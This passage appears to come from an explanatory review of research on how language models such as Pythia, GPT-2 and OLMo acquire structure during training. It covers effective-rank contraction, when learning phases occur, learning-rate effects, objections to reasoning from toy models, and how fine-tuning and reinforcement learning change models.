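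When Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the final contraction disappeared. Several theories of learning in stages, including the one for deep linear networks, assume squared error, so they may describe the early stages correctly but not what happens later.

It is unclear what the contraction means for a model's abilities. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85 per cent. The model can therefore answer these questions without the directions that dominate the effective rank. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

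### Why the timing does not transfer

Larger Pythia models generally went through the n-gram phases in fewer steps than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes took more steps than the smaller. The number of tokens seen did not predict the timing of the phases any better than model size did. Models trained on OpenWebText saw about 0.5 million tokens per step, compared with 2 million for Pythia, and still tended to reach each phase in fewer steps, and so with less than a quarter as many tokens.

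Some early events seem to happen at similar times in small and large models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, as in "I love books." and "I love book." In Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion weights, the correct forms began to gain probability by about 100 million tokens, or 50 training steps. The gains levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens.

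Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also conclude that models learn word forms well before meanings. They base this on the similarity between a word's internal vector during training and its vector at the final checkpoint. This similarity levelled off after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo-3. Both points are about a third of the way through training, so the measure may depend more on the length of the run than on what the model has learned about meaning. Drift in the vectors' coordinates during training could also lower the similarity.

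The learning rate is another reason to be careful about dating when structure appears in training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) compared how OLMo-2-1B grouped different uses of words such as "break" and "run" at 30 checkpoints. The method looks at which vectors are close enough to form connected groups, so it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. During the main part of training, the structure followed a general trend but varied from one checkpoint to the next. It stabilized in a later stage, as the learning rate fell to zero.

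Some of this settling is unavoidable, since weights stop changing when the learning rate reaches zero. Ashoff and Rodu studied only one model and did not vary the learning rate separately. Still, their result is a reason not to date a stage from a single checkpoint taken while the rate is high. A toy model trained at a constant learning rate may never settle.

### Objections to reasoning from toy models

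When researchers invent a language to train a model on, their design choices may determine the result. For example, a model may learn broad categories first because the invented language gives them the strongest correlations. Researchers can use control languages to identify which feature of the data produces the result, but they still have to check whether ordinary text has that feature.

Ravfogel and colleagues used labelled news articles to check whether false statements tend to occur together in real text. About 2.1 per cent of event mentions had the label "certain-false". Given one such mention, the probability that another from the same article has the same label is about 4.3 per cent, roughly twice what chance would predict. This pattern is much weaker than the one in the toy data, where one false attribute makes it certain that the sequence is of the random kind. It also may not concern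 truth at all, because labels of this type record whether an event happened according to the article. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would therefore count as "false".

Sudden learning may also occur only in toy models, since the loss of a large model usually falls smoothly. Liu and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that a smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps, one for each skill. The example with seven overlapping modes showed that this can happen, but a smooth curve is equally compatible with gradual learning. The hypothesis is testable only if researchers can find the individual jumps. Chang and colleagues saw sharp changes in the loss on single tokens, which is some evidence for such jumps.

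A jump in a test score is weaker evidence, because the scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 8 to 33 to 77 per cent. Liu and colleagues score answers by exact match, so some of the emergence they record could come from gradual improvement in per-token accuracy.

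The objection that some abilities never appear in toy models is largely correct. Researchers can't learn when translation emerges by studying a model with 4,192 weights. Studying a series of models of increasing size can help, since the larger Pythia models were better guides to OLMo-2-13B than the smaller ones. Methods can also carry over to larger models even when findings don't. For example, the memorization study on Pythia used a method that its developers had first tested on small networks.

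Toy studies also usually stop at next-token prediction, while developers train models further before release. Li and colleagues followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through three such stages. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

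After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. The training apparently made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrowed the range of solutions it tried, which one would not have predicted from studies of next-token prediction.

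Part of the theory may still apply to reinforcement learning, however. In its simplest form, the gradient for the logits is A(p − y), where y marks the token that the model itself produced and A is how much better the answer scored than expected. This is the same prediction error multiplied by a number, so the updates are still outer products. But the model now produces the training text, which changes as the model does, so there is no fixed table of statistics to learn.

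The hardest objection to answer is that the developers of the most capable models do not publish their checkpoints. The largest model in the studies described here has 13 billion weights. Even among open projects, OLMo-3's released checkpoints begin too late to show when it started to learn word forms, and a similar gap would hide the early dip below chance in Pythia-160M's choice between names. A finding that holds from 14 million to 12 billion weights may well hold at larger sizes, but only the developers can currently check. They could run the n-gram comparison on their own checkpoints and publish the curves without releasing any weights.
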